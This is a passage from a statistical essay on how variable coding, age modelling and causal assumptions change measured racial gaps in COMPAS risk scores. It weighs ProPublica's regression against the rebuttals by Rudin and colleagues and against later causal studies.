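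The objection limits how far the findings apply to probation. It limits the conclusions of Flores and colleagues just as much, because they tested the score on the same pretrial defendants.

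## Coding age, prior offences and charge as categories or numbers

The error rates in the two-by-two tables use only race, score and outcome, so they don't depend on how age or prior offences are coded, but ProPublica's other well-known result can change with the coding. *Machine Bias* reported that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime. This figure is unrelated to the 45 percent false positive rate for Black defendants. It comes from a logistic regression on the filtered file that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, so it depends on how ProPublica turned each covariate into numbers.

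### Ways to code age

With continuous coding, age is entered in years, and a linear model gives each additional year the same effect on the log odds of a higher score. Binning replaces the exact age with a range. ProPublica used three bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old therefore have the same age value in the model, while a 24-year-old and a 26-year-old have different ones.

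Age bands are labels, so they must be converted to numbers before a regression can use them. One-hot encoding gives each band its own yes/no column, so the model estimates a separate effect for each. Ordinal encoding uses a single column of integers, and a linear model treats the steps between them as equal. The integers can follow age order or another order, such as the alphabetical order of the labels.

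| Age | Band | One-hot columns | Integers in age order | Integers in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Less than 25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 35 | 25–45 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | Greater than 45 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |

A regression normally leaves out one of the three one-hot columns, because they always add up to 1 and any one of them can be calculated from the other two. The omitted band becomes the reference category.

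Keeping a column for every category can lead to odd results in studies of which variables matter. Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Relevance Determination for Ordinal Regression in the Context of Feature Redundancies*, fitted a linear model to the COMPAS data with one column for men and another for women. Their method classifies a feature as strongly relevant only if no model can perform well without it. Either sex column can replace the other, so neither can be strongly relevant, however much sex matters, and they classified both as weakly relevant. Removing all the columns for a variable at once avoids the problem. When they did this for race, the model's accuracy fell only from 66.7 to 66.0 percent.

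With two categories, such as felony and misdemeanour, any two different numbers give the same fit in an ordinary regression. The choice between one-hot and ordinal encoding matters only when a variable has three or more categories.

### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's model of who received a medium or high score used one-hot columns for the age bands, a yes/no column for a misdemeanour charge and a plain count of prior offences.

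| Covariate | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25–45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25–45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour (compared with felony) | −0.311 | 0.73 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |
| Female (compared with male) | 0.221 | 1.25 |
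| Constant | −1.526 | – |

The race coefficient is nearly seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is as large as the effect of 1.8 additional prior offences.

Before any adjustment, Black defendants' odds of a higher score in the filtered file were 2.75 times those of white defendants, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.01. Adding the covariates to the model cut this coefficient by more than half.

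### From 0.477 to "45 percent more likely"

The coefficient of 0.477 corresponds to a 61 percent increase in the *odds* of a higher score, but ProPublica reported a change in *probability*, which also depends on the starting probability. Its methodology article does not explain the conversion, though readers can reproduce it from the published coefficients.

The constant gives the log odds for a person with a zero on every covariate. In this model, that is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new offence within two years. His probability of a higher score is

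$$p_0=\frac{e^{-1.526}}{1+e^{-1.526}}=17.9\%$$

For a Black man with the same characteristics, the log odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, which gives a probability of 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, hence "45 percent more likely". In general, if OR is the odds ratio, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\text{OR}}{1-p_0+p_0\,\text{OR}}$$

At a starting probability of 50 percent, the same coefficient makes a higher score only 23 percent more likely. The table applies the coefficient to several kinds of defendant, all men charged with a felony.

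| Defendant | White | Black | Difference | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45, no priors, no new offence | 5.3% | 8.3% | 3.0 points | 56% |
| 25–45, no priors, no new offence | 17.9% | 25.9% | 8.1 points | 45% |
| Under 25, no priors, no new offence | 44.6% | 56.4% | 11.9 points | 27% |
| 25–45, five priors, a new offence | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 17% |

The percentage increase is largest for the older men, for whom the difference in probability is smallest. ProPublica's published figure therefore depends on which age band is the reference category, a choice that does not affect the model's fit. The race coefficient would have been 0.477 with any reference band, but the same conversion would have produced "27 percent more likely" with the youngest band and 56 percent with the oldest.

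About 33 percent of white defendants in the filtered file had a higher score. Starting from that probability, the increase is 34 percent, which is a better summary figure than 45 percent. It would be better still to calculate each defendant's probability twice, once as white and once as Black, and average the results. The odds ratio of 1.61 does not depend on a reference person, but readers easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities.

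ProPublica's figure of 77 percent for the violence score comes from the same arithmetic, with a starting probability of 9.6 percent. If the starting probability were 50 percent, the figure would be 32 percent. ProPublica also reported that young defendants were "6.4 times more likely" than middle-aged ones to get a higher violence score. By the published coefficients, their probability is 7.4 times as high (71 percent against 9.6 percent), so the phrase is correct only if it means an increase of 640 percent.

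### Numbering the age bands

ProPublica's age coefficients, which are 1.308 for the youngest band, 0 for the middle one and −1.356 for the oldest, can be used to test ordinal encoding. The two steps between bands are almost equal, so a straight line should fit well if the integers follow the order of the ages. Alphabetical order puts the middle band first, the oldest second and the youngest last. The table shows the best straight line under each numbering, with the bands weighted equally.

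| Age band | Separate columns | Integers in age order | Integers in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 1.316 | 0.638 |
| 25–45 | 0 | −0.016 | −0.670 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | −1.348 | −0.016 |

With integers in age order, the line is never off by more than 0.016, which would change a probability by less than half a percentage point. With alphabetical integers, the line puts people over 45 above the middle band, although they belong far below it, and overstates their odds of a higher score by a factor of 3.8. This is an illustration from published coefficients, and a real regression would also weight the bands by their size and re-estimate the other coefficients.

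Numbering the age categories alphabetically would probably make the race coefficient too large. According to Rudin and colleagues, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. A line fitted to the alphabetical codes sets the log odds 1.34 too high for people over 45 and 0.67 too low for everyone else, a difference of about 2. If the share of people over 45 were 10 percentage points higher among white defendants, the model would overpredict white defendants' scores relative to Black defendants' scores. The race coefficient would rise by roughly 0.2 to compensate, which is more than 40 percent of ProPublica's estimate.

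Other methods are less sensitive to the numbering. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021) converted the categories in the COMPAS data to numbers, then measured how much each feature contributed to accuracy and to discrimination. Their measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information depends on which people share a category, so swapping the numbers assigned to the categories does not change it. Age and prior offences contributed most to discrimination, and a poor choice of numbers cannot explain that result. The numbering could have affected their second test, in which they trained a classifier and removed one feature at a time.

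Rank-based methods require categories to be in the right order but not evenly spaced. In *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data*, Quan, Booth and Wells (2018) estimated correlations by checking, for pairs of people, whether the person who ranks higher on one variable also ranks higher on the other. They treated age as three ordered levels and kept low, medium and high COMPAS scores separate, whereas ProPublica merged medium and high. With the other variables held constant, they found a direct link between the general score and reoffending among Black defendants but not among white or Hispanic defendants. However, the data contain fewer white and Hispanic defendants, which makes a weak link in those groups harder to detect.

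Quan and colleagues also simulated the effect of merging categories. They divided one of two correlated variables into 16 equal levels, then repeatedly merged the highest level with the next one down. The error in the estimated correlation grew as the number of levels fell. This supports keeping more categories in general, but the simulation did not involve race or a racial gap.

### Age differences within the bands

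ProPublica's regression has separate terms for the youngest and oldest age bands, so the effect of age can take any shape across the three bands. Rudin and colleagues rejected the regression partly because, they wrote, it assumed a linear effect of age, but neither the original nor their own re-run makes that assumption. The stronger objection is that the model ignores age differences within each band.

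ProPublica's coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much age bands could inflate the race coefficient. If typical ages in the three bands are 21, 35 and 55, each additional year lowers the log odds by about 0.09 between the first two bands and 0.07 between the last two. If Black defendants were on average two years younger than white defendants in the same band, the race coefficient would include an age effect of 0.14 to 0.19. Without that effect, it would be about 0.3 instead of 0.477. Using exact age would fix this if the model allowed for a steeper effect at younger ages.

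The date at which an analyst calculates age also matters. COMPAS uses a person's age at the time of scoring, so Rudin and colleagues calculated age on the screening date. ProPublica's methodology article does not give a date. If ProPublica calculated ages in April 2016, when its criminal records end, every age in the file is 15 to 39 months too high. Someone screened at 23 in early 2013 would be listed as 26 and fall in the middle band. A researcher can check for this error by comparing the listed ages with the dates of birth and screening.

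Such an error would affect Black defendants more, because more of them were in their early twenties, but it could explain only a small part of the race coefficient. If the share of middle-band defendants who belonged in the youngest band were 5 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants, the coefficient in that band would be too high by at most 0.07. The coefficient was also no smaller in the re-run with ages at screening.

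### Prior offences as a count or in bins

The linear assumption that Rudin and colleagues criticised does apply to prior offences. ProPublica entered them as a count, so the first offence and the twentieth each add 0.269 to the log odds of a higher score. For the white reference person, the probability of a higher score rises from 18 percent with no priors to 76 percent with ten and 98 percent with twenty. If the first few offences affect the COMPAS score more than later ones, a straight line understates their effect and overstates the effect of a long record. This could bias the race coefficient in either direction, depending on the prior counts at which Black and white defendants differ most.

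Later studies often group the number of prior offences into bins, but they use different boundaries. Khodadadian and colleagues used three bins. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) used five, chosen to hold as close to equal numbers of people as the skewed distribution allowed.

| Prior offences | ProPublica | Khodadadian and colleagues | Kavouras and colleagues |
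|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 4 | 4 | More than 3 | 1–4 |
| 12 | 12 | More than 3 | 10–14 |
| 30 | 30 | More than 3 | 15 or more |

Bins with separate columns allow the effect of a record to level off, but they hide differences inside each bin. With three bins, people with 4 and 14 priors are coded the same, although ProPublica's coefficient implies that the odds of a higher score are 15 times as high for the person with 14. Rudin and colleagues note that Black defendants in Broward tend to have longer criminal histories. If Black defendants in the top bin averaged two more priors than white defendants there, the hidden difference would add 0.54 to their log-odds of a higher score, more than ProPublica's race coefficient. The real effect is probably smaller, because a straight line is likely to exaggerate the effect of additional offences in a long record.

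Coding also affects the fairness measure itself in the work of Kavouras and colleagues, who study recourse, meaning how hard it would be for people with an unfavourable prediction to get a favourable one by changing some of their characteristics. They score the difficulty of a change as 1 for any categorical feature and as the number of steps moved for an ordinal feature. They treated the bins of prior offences as categorical, so going from 15 or more priors to none gets the same score as going from 1–4 to none.

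Suppose a classifier gives a favourable prediction only to people with no priors. In one group, half the people have 1–4 priors and half have 15 or more. In a second group, everyone has 1–4. With categorical coding, the average distance to a favourable prediction is 1 in both groups, so recourse looks equal. With ordinal coding, it is 2.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. The same data could therefore show a disparity or none, depending on how the software classifies one column. Each study used only one coding of the COMPAS data, so neither shows how much the choice changes a measured racial gap in practice.

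### Felony or misdemeanour

The charge variable is the crudest of the three. ProPublica's coding would treat first-degree murder and driving with a revoked licence as equal, since both appear as felony charges in Rudin and colleagues' list of defendants with serious records. A finer scale of seriousness would describe the charges better, but it might not bring the regression closer to the COMPAS formula because, according to Rudin and colleagues, neither the general nor the violence score uses the current charge. The coefficient of −0.311 for a misdemeanour presumably reflects other differences between people charged with felonies and misdemeanours, such as parts of their criminal history or their questionnaire answers.

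### Later reoffending as a covariate

Rudin and colleagues object to using later reoffending as a covariate because nobody could have known it when COMPAS calculated the score. It also cannot properly adjust for the difference in base rates, although ProPublica included it for that purpose.

A hypothetical tool labels 1,000 people in each of two groups as low or higher risk. Each label has the same reoffending rate in both groups, 30 percent for low and 60 percent for higher risk. More people in group A have the higher-risk label, and 51 percent of group A and 39 percent of group B reoffend overall, about the same as the rates for Black and white defendants, respectively, in the two-year file.

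| People | Group A, low | Group A, higher risk | Group B, low | Group B, higher risk | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 700 | 300 | 5.4 |
| Reoffended | 90 | 420 | 210 | 180 | 5.4 |
| Did not reoffend | 210 | 280 | 490 | 120 | 5.4 |

Holding reoffending constant does not change the odds ratio when each label corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups. For each label, the same proportion of people in both groups reoffend, so these proportions cancel in the ratio. A regression of the label on group and reoffending would then show a large "effect" of group even though the difference in labels exactly matches the difference in risk.

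The Broward data come close to this pattern. In the filtered file, the odds ratio of 2.75 falls only to 2.60 among people who did not reoffend and 2.48 among those who did. ProPublica's claim to have adjusted for the difference in reoffending is therefore misleading, because whether a person reoffended is a poor measure of the risk they posed beforehand. This makes the coding of age and prior offences matter more.

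ProPublica's finding would still hold if its regression left out reoffending. The race coefficient would probably rise slightly, to between 0.48 and 0.57, because the reoffending coefficient of 0.686 multiplied by the 13-percentage-point difference in base rates is 0.09.

### The same regression on rebuilt data

Rudin and colleagues re-ran the regression on 5,759 observations and got a race coefficient of 0.521. By that estimate, the Black reference person is 51 percent more likely than the white one to get a higher score, compared with 45 percent in ProPublica's analysis. Differences in processing could explain some of the larger changes in other coefficients.

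| Covariate | ProPublica | Re-run | Possible reason in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.155 | Counts every earlier charge except very minor ones |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 0.491 | Counts almost any new charge |
| Misdemeanour | −0.311 | −0.464 | Identifies the current offence by a different rule |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 1.445 | Uses age on the screening date |
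| Over 45 | −1.356 | −1.489 | Uses age on the screening date |

The smaller coefficient for prior offences need not mean that a criminal record matters less. One arrest can lead to several charges, and if each offence in ProPublica's count corresponded to about 1.7 charges in the rebuilt data, the two coefficients would describe the same effect. Fitting a straight line would also give a smaller coefficient if the effect of a record levels off at high counts and the rebuilt data contain more very high counts.

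The surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's file explains almost none of the change in the result for later reoffending, even though the re-run used only observations with two years of follow-up. In Barenstein's counts, the odds of a higher-risk label were 3.50 times as high for reoffenders as for non-reoffenders before the surplus was corrected and 3.51 times as high afterwards. Rudin and colleagues' broader definition of reoffending is a better explanation. They counted any charge except the most minor ones, whereas ProPublica required a jail booking and excluded some ordinance violations. The additional minor charges probably have a weaker connection to the COMPAS score.

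The finding about sex was less robust than the finding about race. ProPublica reported that women were 19.4 percent more likely than comparable men to get a higher score. In the re-run, the coefficient fell from 0.221 to 0.123, which is not statistically significant and would make women about 11 percent more likely to get a higher score.

The re-run kept ProPublica's three age bands and its linear term for prior offences, so the similar race coefficient doesn't show that those two coding choices have little effect on it.

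## Whether the score depends on race once age is modelled as a curve

ProPublica's regression and the re-run on rebuilt data both use age bands, so neither shows whether using exact age would change the race coefficient. Rudin and colleagues inferred from the scores how COMPAS uses age, subtracted the age effect, and checked whether race helped to predict what remained. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Their reconstruction of the age effect is fairly convincing, but their figures are consistent with a racial gap about as large as the one ProPublica reported.

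### The lowest score at each age

Northpointe's guide describes the raw score as a weighted sum. A higher age at assessment and a higher age at first arrest both lower it. The other inputs are subscales, which combine the answers on one theme, such as education and work. The argument of Rudin and colleagues has four premises:

1. The raw score adds up separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
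2. No subscale term is ever negative.
3. At any age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone whose first arrest came at that age and who has the least risky value on every subscale.
4. At most ages, the data include at least one such person.

If all four are true, the lowest score at each age shows what age contributes. In the Broward data, these lowest scores form a curve that falls steeply among young defendants and then flattens, rather than the straight line that a linear age effect would produce. Rudin and colleagues approximated this curve with three straight segments.

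| Age | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.032 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

They fitted the segments to 100 people with no known criminal involvement before the current offence, after discarding a handful whose recorded ages looked wrong. The violence score's curve is even steeper at the youngest ages, falling by 0.205 a year up to about age 22.

Rudin and colleagues could not fully check that people with the lowest possible score exist at most ages, because they had no data on education, work or drug use. But they found that at many ages several people, up to six, shared exactly the same lowest score, as would happen if the formula had a floor. They also considered whether the curve arose because the data contain more young people, since a larger group is likely to include more extreme scores. When they drew at most 150 people of each age, the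 curve hardly changed.

The missing answers could still distort the start of the curve. The education and work subscale asks about finishing high school, having a trade, and time spent working or studying in the past year. If no 18-year-old in the data gave the least risky answer to all of these, the lowest scores at that age would be too high and the curve too steep. This might affect the first few years, but it probably doesn't explain why the slope stays steep until age 33.

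The curve's slope also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the two ages are equal for the people used to define the curve.

### How an age difference can look like a racial one

The six-year gap in median age between Black and white defendants corresponds to a difference of 0.34 raw-score points on the age curve. If a regression left out age, much of that difference would appear as an effect of race.

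ProPublica did include age, but only as three broad bands. In the journal version of their article, Rudin and colleagues drop the preprint's mistaken claim about a straight line and object instead that the bands are a poor approximation, particularly at younger ages. That objection is sound, because a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old are both in ProPublica's middle band but differ by 0.74 points on the curve.

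If Black defendants were on average two years younger than white defendants within the same age band, the curve would predict raw scores that were higher for Black defendants by 0.11 points up to age 33 and by 0.06 points from 33 to 45. ProPublica's race coefficient of 0.477 corresponds to roughly 0.15 points, if raw scores scatter around the predictions of ProPublica's model about as widely as they do in the linear model of Rudin and colleagues. A two-year age gap within bands could therefore account for between two fifths and three quarters of the coefficient, more than ProPublica's own age coefficients suggest. The published files include exact ages, so the actual age gap within each band would be easy to calculate.

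Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large, which they acknowledge later in the article, although in the abstract they describe such a model as being as "unfair" as COMPAS. They add that the gaps for a very simple model using age and prior offences do match those for COMPAS.

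Rudin and colleagues conclude from this that ProPublica's error rates fail along with its regression. They argue that by adjusting for age and criminal history, ProPublica implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair, yet its error rates adjust for neither. This goes too far, because error rates measure how mistakes are distributed between racial groups, whatever the cause. A score can be identical for people of the same age and record and still wrongly label Black defendants high risk more often, because they are younger on average. Rudin and colleagues suggest comparing error rates within each age group, which would show how much of the gap age explains. They also point out that any policy aimed at young people would still affect Black defendants more.

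### What remains after subtracting the curve

To test directly whether the score depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder. Their models used criminal history, age and age at first arrest, with and without race. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, a kind of average distance between predicted and actual values that gives extra weight to large errors.

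In the preprint, the linear model's error was 0.572 without race and 0.562 with it. The journal version has nearly identical figures and a similar comparison for age.

| Method | Without race | With race | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.507 |
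| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.518 |

*Error in predicting the general raw score after subtracting the age curve.*

Adding race reduces the error by only 2 or 3 percent. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that race is not necessarily an important factor in COMPAS. But prediction error is a poor measure of the gap between two groups, because most of the error comes from differences among individuals of the same race. In a linear model, the two are related by

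$$\text{error}_{\text{without race}}^2-\text{error}_{\text{with race}}^2=b^2\times v$$

where *b* is the racial gap in points and *v* is the variance of race that the other variables do not explain. With the preprint's figures, the left side is 0.327 − 0.316 = 0.011. About half of the defendants are Black, so *v* is at most 0.25. If the whole improvement comes from the difference between Black defendants and everyone else, *b* is at least 0.21 points. For someone under 33, that is the same as being almost four years younger.

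ProPublica's coefficients, converted to raw-score points, imply that leaving out race would raise the linear model's error from 0.562 to about 0.574, close to the 0.572 or 0.573 that Rudin and colleagues found. The conversion is approximate, and the two analyses measure criminal history differently, but the small increase in error is roughly what a racial gap of the size ProPublica found would produce. The increase is also far too large to be chance in a sample like the 5,759 observations in Rudin and colleagues' regression.

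The comparison with age supports the same conclusion. Rudin and colleagues found that adding age barely improved the predictions, and concluded from this that the remainder no longer depends on age. In all four methods, adding race improved the predictions about two to four times as much as adding age did.

The association between race and the score therefore does not disappear when a curve replaces the age bands. Whether it shrinks is unclear from these figures, because Rudin and colleagues did not publish the race coefficient from the model of the remainder. A more direct test would be a logistic regression that enters exact age as a curve and keeps everything else as ProPublica had it.

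### The unmeasured answers and Northpointe's reply

Most of the questionnaire answers behind the score are missing from the public data, so the remaining gap may reflect those answers rather than race itself. The general score uses 26 questionnaire items across three subscales, and Rudin and colleagues could calculate only the four about criminal involvement. They had none of the 12 items on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse. If Black defendants in Broward were more often unemployed, for example, race would help to predict the score even though the software never used it.

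Fewer items are missing than many accounts suggest. The figure of 137 inputs, which Rudin and colleagues also used, comes from the length of the questionnaire. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical article from January 2018, most of those items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

Rudin and colleagues expected the missing subscales to be strongly correlated with race. Age and the available criminal history left much of the score unexplained, so the unmeasured answers are a plausible source of the racial gap. Their conclusion that the score depends only weakly on race is therefore hard to defend. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on whether a court should consider answers to questions such as how hard someone finds it to get a job above minimum wage.

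Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe replied to the article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main objections in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula in the practitioners' guide was "clearly informal" and that discussing transformations of variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation. Jackson and Mendoza's reply supports modelling age as a curve, since it suggests that Northpointe may have transformed age before adding it to the score.

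Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that the models "without age" still contained age at first arrest. A model can partly recover a person's age from that variable, especially for someone arrested for the first time, so the test could miss an age effect that the curve had failed to remove. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none. The objection matters less for race, because the models with and without race both included current age and age at first arrest.

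A more important correction was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they grouped charges from the same day into one arrest, the lowest remaining scores rose more clearly with criminal involvement. Poor measurement of criminal history may therefore partly explain their original finding that COMPAS hardly depends on it. It could also have exaggerated the role of race, since Black defendants had longer records and race would then stand in for the part of the record that the charge counts missed. The response includes new plots based on arrests but does not repeat the comparison of errors with and without race.

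### Models that rely on race and models that do not

Rudin and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the curve. Finding an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses race, because a model without race may fit almost as well. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose that many models predict equally well, and that some rely mainly on race, some on age and some on criminal history. A model that relies less on race must then rely more on one of the other two. An analyst who finds that race matters in one model therefore cannot conclude that it matters in every good model of the data.

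Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this idea into a method. They define a model's reliance on a variable by how much worse its predictions become when the values of that variable are replaced with random ones from the same data. They then search a broad class of flexible models for the greatest and least reliance among those that still predict well. They applied the method to the COMPAS score and concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies are probably not the dominant factors in it.

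That conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Even if it holds, age can be the dominant factor while a real racial gap remains, because a gap of 0.21 points changes prediction error by only about 2 percent.

The argument from many models is strongest against the claim that COMPAS uses race or a proxy for it. ProPublica's regression tested only whether scores differed by race among otherwise similar people. A model without race that predicts almost as well does not explain that difference, because its predicted scores are slightly too low for Black defendants and slightly too high for others.

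### Whether to hold prior offences and the charge constant

Modelling age as a curve leaves open whether a regression should adjust for prior offences and the current charge. Race does not change a person's age, but it may affect how often police stop someone, what charge the person faces and how many offences are recorded. Prior offences and the current charge may therefore be mediators, variables through which part of race's effect on the score passes. Adjusting for them would remove that part from the estimated effect of race.

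Suppose a Black and a white defendant have behaved identically, but police have recorded three prior offences for the Black defendant and two for the white one. By ProPublica's coefficient for priors, the extra offence raises the Black defendant's log odds of a higher score by 0.269. In a regression that controls for priors, this increase counts as an effect of criminal history, so it does not appear in the race coefficient.

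Adjusting for priors can also introduce bias. If police record offences by Black people more readily, a white defendant with three priors has probably committed more offences than a Black defendant with the same number. The white defendant may also have more trouble with drugs or work, which raises the score through questionnaire answers missing from the data. Comparing people with equal priors would then make the racial gap look smaller than it is among people who have behaved alike.

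Leaving out priors has the opposite problem. If Black defendants had committed more offences, for whatever reason, the race coefficient would include the effect of those offences on the score. An analyst should hold priors constant when testing whether COMPAS gives similar scores to people with similar official records, but not when measuring how far race affects the score by any route, including policing. ProPublica's coefficient of 0.477 measures only the racial difference in scores among people with similar records. A model with age and sex but neither priors nor charge would give a useful second figure.

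### A causal analysis of reoffending

Xiong and Gao (*Technical Report*, October 2026) treat priors and charge as mediators. They study recorded reoffending within two years, not the COMPAS score, so their results cannot show whether the score is biased. The results are relevant here because they show how much a finding about race can depend on the type of model.

Xiong and Gao's method, Causal ANOVA, starts from a diagram of assumed causes in which race, sex and age band can each affect reoffending directly or through priors and charge. They simulate 10,000 people, redraw everyone's race while keeping the other random influences fixed, and measure how much the simulated outcomes change. They scale the result so that 0 means race explains none of the variation and 1 means all of it, then average over eight repetitions.

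One fit of the simulation used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can capture curves and interactions, and the other used a linear method.

| Variable | Share explained, boosted trees | Share explained, linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.0497 | 0.0040 |
| Sex | 0.0336 | 0.0026 |
| Age band | 0.1283 | 0.0339 |
| All three together | 0.1659 | 0.0399 |

Xiong and Gao emphasise that both methods rank age first, race second and sex third. But race explains about 5 percent of the variation with boosted trees and 0.4 percent with the linear method, a twelvefold difference. Part of this difference comes from interactions, where the effect of race varies with age or sex. These make up 2.9 of race's 5 percentage points with boosted trees and almost none of its share with the linear method. Without them, race still explains 2.1 percent of the variation with boosted trees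 and 0.4 percent with the linear method. Xiong and Gao do not compare how well the two methods predict new cases, so the larger figure could reflect real patterns that a straight line misses or noise that the trees have fitted.

They also removed the mediators from the diagram. This merges the indirect routes into the direct one but does not hold priors or charge constant, so the total share for race should stay similar. It did, ranging from 0.050 to 0.061. The share for age was less stable, falling from 0.128 to 0.079 without priors. For race, the choice between trees and a linear method mattered far more than the choice of mediators.

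A separate logistic regression left out priors and charge, because controlling for them would block the indirect routes from race to reoffending. Among men aged 25 to 45, white defendants' odds of recorded reoffending were 33 percent lower than Black defendants'. Both analyses use the two-year file, apparently without correcting for its surplus of reoffenders.

### A causal analysis of the score

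Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, split the difference in COMPAS scores between Black defendants and everyone else into three parts. A direct effect goes from race to the score, an indirect effect passes through priors or charge, and a "spurious" effect comes from unmeasured causes that race and the score share, such as where someone lives. The data are not enough to determine these effects exactly, so Rho and colleagues calculate a range of values consistent with the data and a causal diagram.

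They produced the diagram with an algorithm that looks for variables that become independent when others are held fixed, then used background knowledge to rule out some arrows. The final diagram has no route from race to the score, direct or through priors or charge, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect lies between 0.2348 and 0.2771.

That range adds little to a simple comparison. Rho and colleagues use the identity

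$$\text{total difference}=\text{spurious}+\text{indirect}-\text{direct}$$

in which the direct effect is calculated for the reverse change, from Black to non-Black. With the last two terms set to zero, the spurious effect must equal the total difference. In the data, the share of people with a high score was 25.4 percentage points larger among Black defendants than among everyone else, which is close to the middle of the range. The analysis has given the unadjusted gap a causal name without dividing it up.

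Rho and colleagues describe the result as how much more likely a non-Black person would have been to get a high score if they had been Black. This is misleading, because in their diagram changing a person's race would not change the score. They argue more convincingly that the spurious effect is unfair because an algorithm might infer where people live and so disadvantage Black defendants without using race. But the public data do not include the questionnaire answers needed to test this.

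The missing route through priors is the most questionable part of the diagram. Xiong and Gao assume that race can affect priors, and Rho and colleagues use the same route as an example when they introduce their method. Its absence from the COMPAS diagram may depend on how they coded the data. They reduced every variable to two categories:

| Variable | Categories |
|---|---|
| Race | Black, everyone else |
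| Age | Under 30, over 30 |
| Prior offences | 0–2, 3 or more |
| Charge | Misdemeanour, felony |
| COMPAS score | 1–5, 6–10 |

This analysis puts 19-year-olds and 29-year-olds in the same age category, although their raw scores differ by 0.56 points on the curve of Rudin and colleagues. It also groups people with three priors with people who have thirty. Such coarse categories can hide real links between variables or create false ones, and the algorithm relies on those links to draw the diagram. Rho and colleagues caution that a different algorithm or different variable definitions could change their results. Their sampling method can handle more than two categories, so researchers could repeat the analysis with finer measures of age and criminal history.

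## How studies choose, code and report the racial groups they compare

The COMPAS data contain six racial labels, which researchers can drop, merge or keep. ProPublica compared Black defendants with white defendants, while Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim compared them with all other defendants. The choice of comparison group changes the size of the racial gaps more than the thirty-day rule does, but Black defendants have a higher false positive rate in every version of the analysis.

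### The six labels

The Broward sheriff's office assigned the race labels, and ProPublica used them unchanged. The Responsibly toolkit lists the number of people with each label in the filtered file.

| Label in the data | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% |

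The labels resemble those of the US census, but *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) notes that the sheriff's list has no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and that it treats Hispanic as a race, whereas the census treats it as an ethnicity. Someone who is both Black and Hispanic therefore has only one of these labels in the Broward data.

ProPublica did not explain how the sheriff's staff decided which race to record, for example by asking people or by looking at them, and police practice varies from place to place. If staff recorded some Hispanic people as white, the error rates for white defendants partly describe Hispanic defendants. The public files include surnames, so a researcher could estimate how often this happened.

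### Dropping, merging or keeping groups

Studies that drop groups usually keep only Black and white defendants, as Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp did. This removes 894 people, or 14 percent of the filtered file. Others keep everyone but merge some of the labels, for example by comparing either Black defendants or white defendants with everyone else. ProPublica kept all six labels in its regression but published error tables only for Black defendants, white defendants and all defendants together.

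Those three tables are enough to calculate the error rates for other groupings in the two-year file. Subtracting the counts for Black defendants from the totals gives the counts for everyone else, and subtracting those for white defendants as well gives the counts for the four smaller groups combined.

| Measure | Black | White | Four smaller groups | Everyone except Black | Everyone except white |
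|---|---|---|---|---|---|
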